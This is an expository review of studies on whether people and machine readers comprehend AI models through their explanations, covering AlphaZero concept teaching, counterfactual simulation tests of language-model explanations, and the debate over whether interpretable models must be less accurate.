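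Ai and colleagues analysed data from 58 online workers whose initial scores were close to average. Half saw nine training positions with MIPlain's explanations in words and pictures, and the other half saw similar positions with only the correct answers.

| Moves needed to win | Effect of the explanations | How the window accounts for it |
|---|---|---|
| One | No clear difference | Using the rule costs no less than solving the problem directly |
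| Two | Better | Within both bounds |
| Three | Worse | Too many rules to learn |

The evidence that explanations harmed performance is stronger than the evidence that they helped. The p-value, the chance of a difference at least this large if explanations had no effect, was 0.005 for the harm and 0.028 for the benefit. A strict correction for comparing three types of position requires a p-value below about 0.017, which only the result for harm meets. Outside the window, people who had seen a correct strategy in plain words did worse than people who had worked things out for themselves. Ai and colleagues think the people who saw the strategy learned parts of it and applied them wrongly.

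The trial doesn't establish the window itself. The researchers estimated how many rules people could manage from what participants in the same experiment wrote about their strategies. They arrived at two rules for the online workers and four for a small group of students. A stronger test would fix the limit first and then predict which explanations do harm. The harm could also have come from something else about the positions that take three moves to win, since these are harder in general and only one set of rules fell outside the learning bound.

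A model's rules can stay the same while people's comprehension of them improves. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022), people with no programming background learned to merge two sorted lists and to sort a jumbled one. Those who learned merging first became better at sorting than those who learned sorting first, and some rediscovered the method of dividing a list into parts, sorting the parts and merging them. Someone who already knows how to merge has fewer new rules to find when she learns to sort. King similarly thinks that programs that make scientific discoveries should adapt their teaching to what each scientist already knows.

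A well-written explanation can also fail to improve comprehension. In the 2025 trial by Ai and colleagues, learners gained no advantage from explanations that had earned higher ratings than hand-made templates or explanations from a language model alone.

### Learning from AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a chess program from Google DeepMind that learned by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. It combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves. One layer of the network represents each position as 16,384 numbers, and nobody can follow how they lead to a move. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) reports an attempt to teach some of the program's chess concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

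They began by looking for concepts in the network's internal numbers. When AlphaZero searches, it prefers one line of play and rejects others. The researchers looked for a list of weights, v, that gives the preferred line at least as high a score as the rejected one at every step:

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

z⁺ stands for the network's internal numbers in the preferred line, and z⁻ for those in the rejected line. The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. With only three internal numbers, z⁺ might be (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) and z⁻ (0.3, 0.2, 0.6). The weights (1, 0, 0) then give scores of 0.9 and 0.3, so the first number may represent the idea behind the plan. The method favours weights that are mostly zero. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), tested the method on concepts that people had already labelled. The inequalities held for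 99% of new cases when the concept was the presence of a particular piece, and for 76% when it came from the chess program Stockfish.

Schut and colleagues tested each candidate concept on a weaker version of AlphaZero from earlier in its training. They kept a concept only if this version rarely chose the same moves as the final program at first, but learned to do so from examples. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from human games could account for them just as well, leaving less than 2% of the original candidates.

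The grandmasters first solved puzzles based on three or four of these concepts, four per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new ones. They received no name or description of any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
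| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it further along the same diagonal, inviting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position, but without the pawn move this sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

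All four players improved, but the evidence is weak. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen about 11% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but with changes this varied, the usual calculation would give a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would then be less certain than reported, though still probably real.

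It's also unclear what caused the grandmasters' improvement. When the researchers taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, they compared training on a concept with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they made no such comparison for the grandmasters. The grandmasters may have just learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players at this level are less prone to it. Having a second group of grandmasters study random AlphaZero positions would help settle the question, if enough grandmasters could be found.

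If the gain is real, the players came to comprehend a little of what AlphaZero does without being able to follow how it does it. The test was a forward simulation, in which the players had to predict the program's moves. It also comes close to Michie's ultra-strong criterion, because AlphaZero's moves are usually better than the players' own. But the players did not learn the program's steps, and even the researchers found it hard to say what the puzzles for a single concept have in common.

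The chess masters who received Thompson's 71-move win saw only that one line of play, while the four grandmasters saw groups of positions that the researchers had selected because a machine could learn from them. Carefully selected examples may therefore partly compensate for a model's form being hard to understand.

### Experts and longer training

The results from the apartment, rule-set and island experiments may not carry over to professionals, because most of the people who had trouble with readable models were online workers who spent an hour or less on the task. A surveyor who had priced apartments with the two-input formula for a year would surely know about its weakness with bathrooms. Some of the evidence supports this objection. The researchers who designed the apartment experiments found the model's weakness by reading it. In the island game, the students could describe more of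 the hardest strategy than the online workers could, although there were only 13 students. Lage and colleagues accept that their tasks were designed with expert users in mind and were hard for lay people.

More recent studies haven't settled the matter. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people predicted bike demand with a model's help. Those who could see how the model worked did not differ significantly in accuracy from those who had a black box (p = 0.09), and transparency accounted for only about 1% of the variation in their errors. This fits the apartment results, but both studies tested a single task rather than months of professional use.

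In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), doctors, consultants and trainees in dermatology diagnosed skin diseases with a model as a second opinion, and 104 lay people did a simulated task. Only the lay study included groups that received no explanations, so the expert study can compare kinds of help for dermatologists but can't show whether they would have done as well with the model's answer alone.

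Experts can also spot a model's mistakes from their knowledge of the subject, so catching them doesn't show that the readable form helped. To test whether it does, a hospital could give some doctors the readable model and others the same predictions from a black box for several months. It could then test both groups on unusual patients for whom the model is known to be wrong, and separately ask them to predict the model's output.

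## Testing comprehension of language models

A doctor predicting a model's risk score knows what kind of answer to give, but a language model is harder to predict because it accepts any text and replies in text. A tester could try all eight combinations of answers on the bank's scorecard, but nobody can try every possible input to a language model, and small changes in wording can affect its replies in ways few testers would think of. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, give the example of a user who asked Gemma-3-27B, a language model from Google, to explain some computer code. Part of the code picked a random whole number from 2 to 11, but in 26 of 30 replies Gemma got this range wrong, typically giving it as 2 to 9. The code used the names "max" and "min" for the numbers 10 and 2, although 10 was not the maximum. With the names changed to "a" and "b",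 Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 replies. Because replies vary, a tester has to collect many and compare how often a behaviour occurs.

A language model also can't be written in a short form that people can read. Gemma-3-27B has about 27 billion weights, and printing them would help a reader even less than printing the bank's 300 trees. Unlike a scorecard, though, a language model can explain its answers in words. It may write out its reasoning before it answers, in a chain of thought, or justify the answer afterwards. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes how understandable these explanations are from how useful and how faithful they are. Researchers often test an explanation by checking whether a reader can use it to predict what the model will do next.

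### A counterfactual simulation test, step by step

The usual test is a form of counterfactual simulation. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran one with questions from StrategyQA, a collection of 2,780 yes-or-no questions that require some unstated knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. One of their items went as follows:

1. The researchers asked a language model whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. It answered no.
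2. They collected its explanation. Oscars and pins have different purposes, shapes and weights, and the game would probably damage the Oscars.
3. They altered the question by supposing that someone had modified the Oscars to match the size, shape and weight of standard pins.
4. A reader predicted the model's answer to the altered question, first without the explanation and then with it.
5. The researchers put the altered question to the model and checked whether the prediction matched its answer.

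The alteration removes the objection about shape and weight, but the Oscars still have a different purpose and the game might still damage them. In this case, a reader could understand every word of the explanation and still not know which objection matters more.

### People and machines on the same questions

Hong and Roth recruited 28 student volunteers, most of them frequent users of language models, to predict GPT-4's answers. They altered each of 50 questions in seven ways. In three of these, a language model wrote a new follow-up question. Each of the other four made a specific kind of change, such as adding a fact or replacing "all" with "some".

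| How the question changed | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| New question by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| New question by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| New question by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| An assumption reversed, as with the Oscars | 36% | 40% |
| Facts added | 76% | 82% |
| A key word replaced | 76% | 80% |
| A word such as "all" made weaker or stronger | 82% | 84% |
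| All seven | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Accuracy was two percentage points higher with explanations, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. This difference could easily be due to chance. If 100 predictions changed, 57 from wrong to right and 43 from right to wrong, a split at least that uneven would occur about 19% of the time even if explanations made no difference. Practice may also account for some of the gain, because the volunteers always saw the questions without explanations first. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

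The kind of alteration mattered far more than the explanation. When the alteration reversed an assumption, people did worse than chance. Their notes suggest that the explanations often left out the condition that had changed. Explanations helped when they included a criterion that applied directly to the new question, but they could also mislead. One volunteer read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth present this as an example of a plausible detail leading someone away from a correct prediction.

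Hong and Roth gave the same kind of test to two language models, GPT-3.5 and the stronger GPT-4.1. Explanations raised accuracy by an average of 30 to 32 points for GPT-3.5 and 15 to 16 points for GPT-4.1. These gains are not directly comparable with the volunteers' two points, because the models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while the volunteers always had to choose.

Counting unattempted questions as wrong inflates the machines' gains from explanations. In one condition, GPT-4.1 predicted GPT-4's answers to questions with a weakened or strengthened word. Reading GPT-4's chains of thought raised its accuracy from 32.9% to 56.3%, mostly because it attempted 66.1% of the questions instead of 39.2%. The share of its attempts that were right hardly changed, from 83.9% to 85.3%. If it had tossed a coin for each question it declined, its expected accuracy would have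 risen from about 63% to 73%, a gain of ten points instead of 23.

### The share of errors corrected

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) report a larger test, using only machine readers, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to make yes-or-no judgements about people described in six existing data sets, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave. Each altered question described another case from the same data set that differed in at most two details. This kept the cases realistic, whereas invented changes can produce medically impossible patients. A seventh data set, containing moral dilemmas for a self-driving car, needed a different method. Five other language models, or versions of the same ones, then predicted the answers to the altered questions, with and without seeing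 the explanations.

Explanations raised the readers' average accuracy for every one of the 18 models, by between 3.8 and 10.8 points. Mayne and colleagues also report the share of the gap closed. Their baseline is the reader's own score without an explanation, so the measure gives the share of errors that explanations correct:

share of errors corrected = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

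The normalized simulatability gain is the share of readers' prediction errors that explanations eliminate. For Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, accuracy rose from 70.37% to 81.19% with explanations, so the gain is 10.82 / 29.63 ≈ 36.5%. Out of 1,000 predictions, readers would make about 296 errors without explanations and 188 with them. Gemma's gain was the highest, and the lowest was 11.0%, for the tiny Qwen 3 0.6B.

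The score reflects the net change in errors, so the 108 fewer errors could mean that explanations corrected 108 predictions and introduced no new errors, or that they corrected 148 and introduced 40. A negative score means that readers made more errors with the explanations than without them. On the moral dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%, or about 130 errors with its explanations for every 100 without them. Averaged over all 18 models, the score ranged from 6.0% on the dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes cases.

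One dilemma shows how a model's explanation can mislead. GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on, explaining that it would avoid active measures when the numbers were equal. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, killing the men. A reader who believed the explanation would have expected it to drive straight on again.

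For the ten models that Mayne and colleagues list, the share of cases in which all five readers were wrong about the model's answer despite having its explanation ranged from 5.8 to 15.1%. They call these explanations highly misleading, which is too strong, because the count doesn't show whether the readers would have been right without them. Some errors are also unavoidable because models vary their answers. Even a reader who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question could correct only 77.8% of the errors. Readers actually corrected 35.6%, so most of the remaining errors have another cause.

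### What readers learn from an explanation

An explanation may improve predictions even if the reader learns little about the model that wrote it. Without explanations, the readers in the study by Mayne and colleagues often expected an altered case to change the answer when it didn't. One reader, Qwen3-32B, made this mistake in 38.8% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and in 20.4% when it had explanations. Any text that makes the original answer seem well supported could therefore provide some of the benefit.

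To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations corrected 35.9% of errors and the borrowed ones 31.7%. Across five families, the models' own explanations did better by between 1.7 and 4.3 points. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. The evidence for a small advantage is good, but borrowed explanations were about nine tenths as effective, so readers mostly learned how language models in general tend to judge such cases, rather than what was distinctive about one model.

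A later paper by the Vienna researchers, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), supports the same conclusion. Hong and Roth had a language model predict how three others would answer questions about a passage of text. Seeing a chain of thought by Llama-3-8B raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 24.0 percentage points for Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models' answers.

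The best kind of explanation seems to depend on the test. In that experiment, chains of thought raised exact matches by 18 to 24 points, while justifications written after the answer raised them by only 3 to 4.5. On StrategyQA, the two kinds of explanation did about equally well. For the Qwen 3 models, Mayne and colleagues found that the short explanations shown to users, averaging 135 words, were more useful than the hidden reasoning, which averaged 722 words.

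Results are less encouraging for the varied requests people make in ordinary use. Karvonen and colleagues collected surprising replies, mostly from real conversations, and used software to edit the prompts and find out what caused the replies. They then trained models to explain such behaviour. On cases kept out of training, the explanations helped weak machine readers but misled strong ones, because their confident, specific claims were often wrong. The researchers also gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools for examining a model's internal activity, including sparse autoencoders. None of the tools helped it predict the effects of edits better than it could from the conversation alone. Their output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever that the feature caused the behaviour.

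### Readers that bypass the explanation

A machine reader may already know enough about a task to predict a model's answers without learning anything about the model. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with text classifiers, which are language models trained to sort texts into classes. One sorted biographies by occupation, and others sorted film reviews or online comments. The readers were four language models with up to 15 billion parameters. Some received examples of the classifier's decisions and explanations of them, while others received only a description of the task and the names of the classes.

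Readers who were given only the class names, without any explanation, still agreed with the classifier more than 70% of the time on several data sets. Poché and colleagues suspect that the readers mainly classify the texts themselves. This can't fully account for the high scores, because the researchers chose the texts so that the classifier misclassified half of them. A reader who classified every text correctly would agree with it only 50% of the time. To reach 70%, a reader has to share at least 40% of its errors. Perhaps the same texts mislead both, or some of the labels treated as correct are doubtful.

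Adding explanations usually made little difference to readers' scores. For a classifier that distinguished dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method listed "teeth" and "Dentistry" as signs of a dentist, while another listed only academic terms such as "Professor" as signs against. Readers averaged 71.2% with either method. Telling them to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores. Explanations helped most when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't prove that readers ignored the explanations, which may have contained little they could use.

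One remedy is to hide the class names, so that "surgeon" becomes "Class 0" and the reader has to work out what it means. But an explanation can then do well just by revealing the name. Poché and colleagues created a deliberately useless explanation that linked each hidden class to its real name, and it beat every genuine method. If the bank hid the words "approve" and "refuse", an explanation that revealed which was which would help a reader who knows about lending guess well, even if it contained nothing about how the bank's model decides. Removing the class names from explanations wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a synonym can reveal the same thing.

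Poché and colleagues recommend several controls:

- Include many cases that the model gets wrong, so that knowing the right answer is not enough.
- Include an explanation that only leaks the labels, and check that genuine explanations beat it.
- Use several machine readers, preferably capable ones, and report each one's results separately.
- Repeat the test enough times for stable results, and report the size of each effect as well as its statistical significance.
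- Choose new or difficult tasks that the readers can't easily solve from what they already know.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use a stricter version of the first control. When a language model writes the altered questions, they keep only those that the reader and the model being explained answer differently, so a reader who just gives her own answer will fail. Training models to write reasoning that made their answers easier to predict raised a machine reader's accuracy on these questions by only about two points. The reader's score rose by about 35 points on questions with a planted hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, where the reader only had to work out whether the hint had changed the answer. The filter makes the test fairer, but it keeps only questions where the model surprises the reader, so the scores don't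 show how predictable the model is in general.

The critique by Poché and colleagues weakens the results of Mayne and colleagues less, because they subtract the score each reader gets without an explanation, so a reader that ignored explanations would show no gain. But the subtraction can't show whether an explanation taught the reader about the model or only about the task, and the success of borrowed explanations suggests that much of the gain came from learning about the task.

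### Whether a machine can stand in for a person

The practical case for machine readers is strong. With them, Mayne and colleagues could test 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions each, or 126,000 cases, while the volunteers on StrategyQA made 700 predictions in each condition. Researchers even use machine readers to score small tabular-data models that people could read themselves. Machines can also repeat a test under slightly different conditions without fatigue or memory of the last attempt. If a machine reader predicts better with an explanation, and the controls rule out leaks and shortcuts, the explanation must contain some usable information. The five machine readers also ranked the 18 models fairly consistently, with an agreement of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

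However, agreement among machines is weak evidence about people. Language models are trained on much the same text, so a machine reader may share the tendencies of the model it is predicting. But people tend to judge a language model by what they find difficult themselves, and they may forget an explanation once they can no longer see it.

In the StrategyQA experiment, GPT-3.5's predictions matched the volunteers' about 60% of the time and GPT-4.1's about 57%, compared with 50% expected by chance. Explanations helped the volunteers most on questions with added facts, where they gained six points, but helped both models least on those questions. The human differences are too small to be certain, and GPT-4.1 was already attempting nearly all of these questions without help. Even so, a researcher who had used the models to decide where to show explanations would have picked the wrong questions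 for these volunteers. In their later paper, Hong and Roth describe it as an open question how closely machine predictions match human thinking.

A machine reader's success is evidence that an explanation contains useful information, but only weak evidence that a person would comprehend the model after reading it. Machines are better suited to choosing what to test on people. For example, the AlphaZero researchers used a weaker version of the program to select chess concepts for the grandmasters. On StrategyQA, the volunteers' confidence rose sharply while their predictions barely improved, and testing only the machines' accuracy would have missed that rise in confidence.

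## Whether intelligible models must perform worse

Testing whether people comprehend a model would have little point if every model they could follow performed badly. The bank's three-rule scorecard is right for 87% of applicants and the 300 trees for 89%, which seems to support this worry. One pair of models can't show that readable models always do worse, but a short argument seems to prove it for every task.

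### The subset argument

Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks*, set out the argument in order to criticise it. Its steps are:

1. A developer wants the best-performing model in some class M, such as all the programs that could turn a loan application into a decision.
2. The models that people can follow form a subset of M, called I.
3. Every model in I is also in M, so the best model in I can't perform better than the best model in M.
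4. In practice I is usually much smaller than M, so its best model almost always performs worse.
5. Developers are under constant pressure to improve accuracy, so intelligibility is a luxury they can do without.

If P(f) is the performance of a model f, the third step is an inequality:

max P(f) for f in I ≤ max P(f) for f in M

The best model in I can't outperform the best in M, but it can perform equally well. Suppose M contains just five models, which are right 89, 89, 88, 87 and 82% of the time, and I contains only the second and the last, because those are the only ones a loan officer can follow. The best model in I and the best in M are then both right 89% of the time, so the bank loses no accuracy by ruling out the other three.

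The fourth step is therefore the weak one. We can't tell from a subset's small size alone whether it contains one of the best models. Whether there is a performance gap, and how large it is, depends on the task and has to be determined from evidence.

Zhou and Danks's own objection is to the fifth step, which assumes that accuracy is the only thing anyone wants from a model. They also deny that there is a single set I, since people need to know different things about a model. Software can often find what a refused applicant should change just by querying the model, even if it is a deep neural network. But an engineer who wants to repair the network needs to follow its internal steps, which is almost never possible with current methods. The engineer's needs therefore restrict the choice of model far more than the applicant's do.

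### Breiman's grades and Rudin's reply

The belief in a trade-off is older than the subset argument. The statistician Leo Breiman helped develop CART, a standard method of training decision trees, and later random forests, in which many trees vote, as in the bank's ensemble. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction.

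He had seen how readable a decision tree could be when he showed a group of Colorado judges one that predicted delays in criminal cases. One of its questions separated out District N, where cases took longer. On his way out, he heard one judge telling another that he had known the people there were dragging their feet. The judge had read the tree correctly, but it didn't show why the cases took longer.

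To compare predictions, Breiman tested both methods on ten data sets. These are six of them:

| Data set | Errors, single tree | Errors, forest |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |
| Letters of the alphabet | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Types of glass | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Shuttle | 0.062% | 0.007% |

The forest made fewer errors than the tree on all ten data sets, but its lead varied widely. It made almost three quarters fewer errors on letters and only about 4% fewer on diabetes. On the shuttle data, the tree made nine errors in 14,500 cases and the forest made one, so the ninefold difference is a difference of eight cases. Breiman concluded that "Simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors," but his figures support the narrower claim that forests predict better than trees trained with CART.

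Fifteen years later DARPA, a research agency of the US defence department, illustrated the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability with a chart in its call for proposals on explainable AI. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, criticised the chart in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She called it a myth that there is "necessarily" a trade-off, and wrote that the chart's smooth decline in accuracy as interpretability rises is unusual when the inputs are meaningful. She also thought it unfair to compare CART, a method from 1984, with a deep learning model from 2018 and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate. She added that anyone can create an artificial trade-off by removing parts of a complex model until it performs worse.

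People who repeat her claim sometimes leave out its limits. She made it particularly for structured data with a good representation, such as a table with meaningful columns, and she allowed that some high-stakes decisions might require a complete black box. A trade-off could also be common even if it isn't necessary.

Researchers still publish charts like DARPA's. Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025) print one in *Transparent AI*, though they also say that interpretability and accuracy need not conflict. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) rank kinds of model by their own judgement and warn readers not to treat the ranking as definitive. They put ensembles of decision trees towards the interpretable end, whereas Breiman had given forests an F for interpretability. Because experts can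 disagree this much about where a model belongs on such a chart, the chart's shape is weak evidence that intelligible models must perform worse.

Gambhir and colleagues contrast interpretability with expressivity, which they define precisely as the range of functions that a kind of model can approximate. One kind is more expressive than another if it can approximate at least everything the other can. This is a version of the subset argument and has the same gap, because the ability to fit a complicated curve improves predictions only if the outcome follows one. They often advise choosing the most interpretable model that is just expressive enough for the problem.

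### Why many good models may include a simple one

One argument against Breiman comes from his own observation that very different models often have almost the same error. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five inputs out of 30 for a linear equation, and many of the resulting equations typically have an error within 1% of the lowest. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting points and got 32 distinct solutions that predicted about equally well.

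The Rashomon set, or set of near-optimal models, contains every model whose error is within a small margin ε of the lowest:

{f in M : error(f) ≤ lowest error in M + ε}

Suppose that no possible model makes fewer errors than the bank's ensemble, which misclassifies 11% of applicants. If the set contains every model within two percentage points of the ensemble's error rate, it includes the scorecard, which misclassifies 13%, but a margin of one point would exclude it. The bank has to choose the margin, and a natural first choice is a gap too small to distinguish from chance on its test cases.

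Breiman's examples show that there are many good models, but not that simple ones can match complex ones, since all 140,000 equations use five inputs. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that when there are many different good models, some of them are likely to be interpretable. As a rough illustration, if each good model had a 1% chance of being readable, independently of the others, the chance that at least one was readable would be about 10% for ten good models, 63% for a hundred and over 99.9% for a thousand. But good models often resemble one another, so a thousand of them could all be unreadable for the same reason.

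The mathematical version of the argument doesn't treat readability as a matter of luck. It comes from *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), by Semenova, Rudin and Parr, and concerns how close complex functions are to simple ones. Suppose the best model of a borrower's risk is this curve, where x is her debt on a scale from 0 to 1:

risk = 0.2 + 0.5x + 0.1x²

The straight line 0.1875 + 0.6x is never more than 0.0125 away from the curve. If the near-optimal set includes every function within 0.02 of the curve, it includes this line, which is easier to follow. If the curve's last term were x² instead of 0.1x², every straight line would be at least 0.125 away from it at some point, so the set would include no straight lines. A larger near-optimal set is more likely to contain a simple function that can replace a complicated one.

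This works only if the simple class of models can closely approximate the complex one and the set of near-optimal models is large. Rudin thinks the second condition usually holds when outcomes are noisy, meaning that two cases with identical inputs can turn out differently. For example, two borrowers with the same file may have different outcomes because one later loses her job.

Noise makes models harder to tell apart by their accuracy. Suppose one model predicts with 95% accuracy whether borrowers would normally repay, and another does so with 90% accuracy. Chance events then reverse the outcome for 30% of borrowers, regardless of whether either model was right about them. The first model's accuracy falls to 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 68%, and the second's falls to 66%. The gap shrinks from five points to two, so a two-point margin now includes both models.

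Noise also affects the choice of model. According to Rudin, it makes training results vary more, so complicated models do worse on new cases and developers move to a simpler class. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) adds that simpler classes tend to contain a larger fraction of good models. The researchers measured this fraction for decision trees and linear models on 19 data sets, and it fell as the class became more complex. A simpler class can still contain fewer good models. If 10% of a thousand simple models are good and 1% of a million complex ones are, there are 100 good simple models and 10,000 good complex ones.

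Rudin accepts that the argument doesn't carry over to tasks with little noise, such as deciding whether a picture contains a chair, where the right answer doesn't vary by chance. She agrees that complex neural networks dominate work on images and language. Breiman's table partly fits her distinction. The forest had a large lead on letters and digits, where the right answer is seldom in doubt, and almost none on diabetes. However, it also halved the errors on breast cancer, and the table includes too few medical tasks to show which result is typical.

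She goes too far when she says it is clear "both empirically and theoretically" that noisy outcomes remove the trade-off. The theory assumes that simple functions can closely approximate the complex ones, which is much of what a sceptic would dispute. It also implies that a simpler model exists without giving a way to find it, and a particular reader may not be able to follow that model. For example, a cubic equation is simpler than one with tenth powers, but most loan officers would still struggle to follow it.

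Whether simple models perform worse also depends on which models count as simple. Rudin says that Breiman had in mind only linear models and CART trees, whereas she includes anything that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, such as carefully optimised trees and sums of curves. A linear model has to make the risk of reoffending rise or fall steadily with age, but a sum of curves can let it fall and then level off, which she considers more realistic. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, she and her co-authors deny that there is a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but concede that there is almost always one between accuracy and sparsity, especially for extremely small models. For someone who has to apply the rules from memory, an extremely small model may be the only intelligible kind, in which case making the model intelligible to them would usually mean giving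 up some accuracy.

### Limited data and repairable errors

The subset argument compares the best possible models, but developers have to use the models that training finds. With limited data, a good model is harder to find in a large class, because many models in the class fit the training cases by coincidence. Suppose the best possible rule list would misjudge 12% of loan applicants and the best possible ensemble 10%. Training on a thousand past loans might produce a rule list that misjudges 13% and an ensemble that misjudges 14%. The rule list would then perform better, even though the inequality between the best possible models still holds.

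Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair Isaac, described a real case in a comment on Breiman's paper. All his models with 27 to 36 characteristics performed equally well on test data, and adding adjustments for combinations of characteristics did not improve them. A colleague had trained a neural network with 2,000 connection weights on the same data, and Hoadley's "Fat Scorecard" slightly outperformed it. Breiman replied that this was an exception. Rudin, who recounts the exchange, thinks it is the norm and cites more recent experiments on credit data with similar results. However, even a scorecard with 27 characteristics is much harder to use than the bank's, which has three.

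Readable models lose the advantage they get from limited data as more data are collected. If the bank collected 100,000 loans, the shortfalls in the invented example might shrink to 0.1 and 0.4 points. The rule list would then be wrong about 12.1% of applicants and the ensemble about 10.4%, making the ensemble clearly better. A comparison on a small data set may therefore not hold at a company with millions of customers.

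Readable models can also gain accuracy after training, because people find mistakes in them. From 2007 Rudin worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York's manholes. The data included dispatchers' typed notes and electrical records going back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, but her team could discuss the regression models with power engineers. The engineers' comments helped the team correct the data and refine the problem. She reports that this made the predictions more accurate overall. *Interpretable Machine Learning* therefore judges accuracy over the whole process of turning data into knowledge, not just on one fixed data set.

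The manhole project had no comparison group, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the form of the model. A black box trained on the data the engineers had corrected might have improved as much or more. People also don't always notice what a readable model shows them. In the apartment experiments, participants who could see the formula overlooked the extra bathrooms. Some repairs also lower the measured score. For example, removing the asthma rule from a hospital's pneumonia model makes the model safer, but its predictions match the records less well.

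### Sixteen readable methods on 216 data sets

Rudin's claim should hold best on tabular data, where there are now large comparisons of readable methods. Billa and colleagues tested nine methods on 137 regression data sets, where the task is to predict a number, and seven methods on 79 data sets where the task is to classify items into two classes. They tuned each method separately for each data set and trained more than 700,000 models in all.

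For regression, they used R², the share of the variation in the outcome that a model accounts for. R² is 0 for a model that always predicts the average and 1 for a model that predicts perfectly. For classification, they used the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the positive cases and is usually right when it marks a case as positive.

The ranking was clear in regression, with explainable boosting machines first. Like the later pneumonia model, they add up a curve for each input. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, came next, along with a neural network built as a sum of curves and a linear method with added squares and products. Ordinary linear models, decision trees and a method that copies the most similar past cases ranked lowest. When Billa and colleagues compared scores instead of ranks, the boosting machines' lead over symbolic regression was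 not statistically significant.

In classification, there was hardly any order among the methods. The boosting machines had a slight advantage and naive Bayes, a simple probability method, did badly, but the others overlapped. This may be because a classifier only has to put each case on the right side of a threshold. If one model gives a borrower a 70% chance of repaying and another gives her 95%, she is approved either way, so the difference between the estimates doesn't affect the result. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Billa and colleagues found the same lack of order with the Brier score, which measures the accuracy of the probabilities themselves.

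Of the readable methods, only naive Bayes was clearly a poor choice in general, so a bank that classifies applicants could start with whichever of the others its staff find easiest to read. It would still have to try several, because the best method varied from one data set to the next. The features of a data set that Billa and colleagues measured, such as its size and the balance between classes, did not reliably predict which method would perform best.

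The comparison also tests Rudin's complaint about CART. One of the seven classifiers searches for the best small tree instead of choosing one question at a time. Its trees were much smaller than ordinary ones, but they performed about the same or slightly worse and took roughly a hundred times longer to train. This supports the idea that simpler models of similar quality often exist, but not the hope that optimised trees would match the leading methods. The optimiser works only with yes-or-no inputs, which may have limited its performance.

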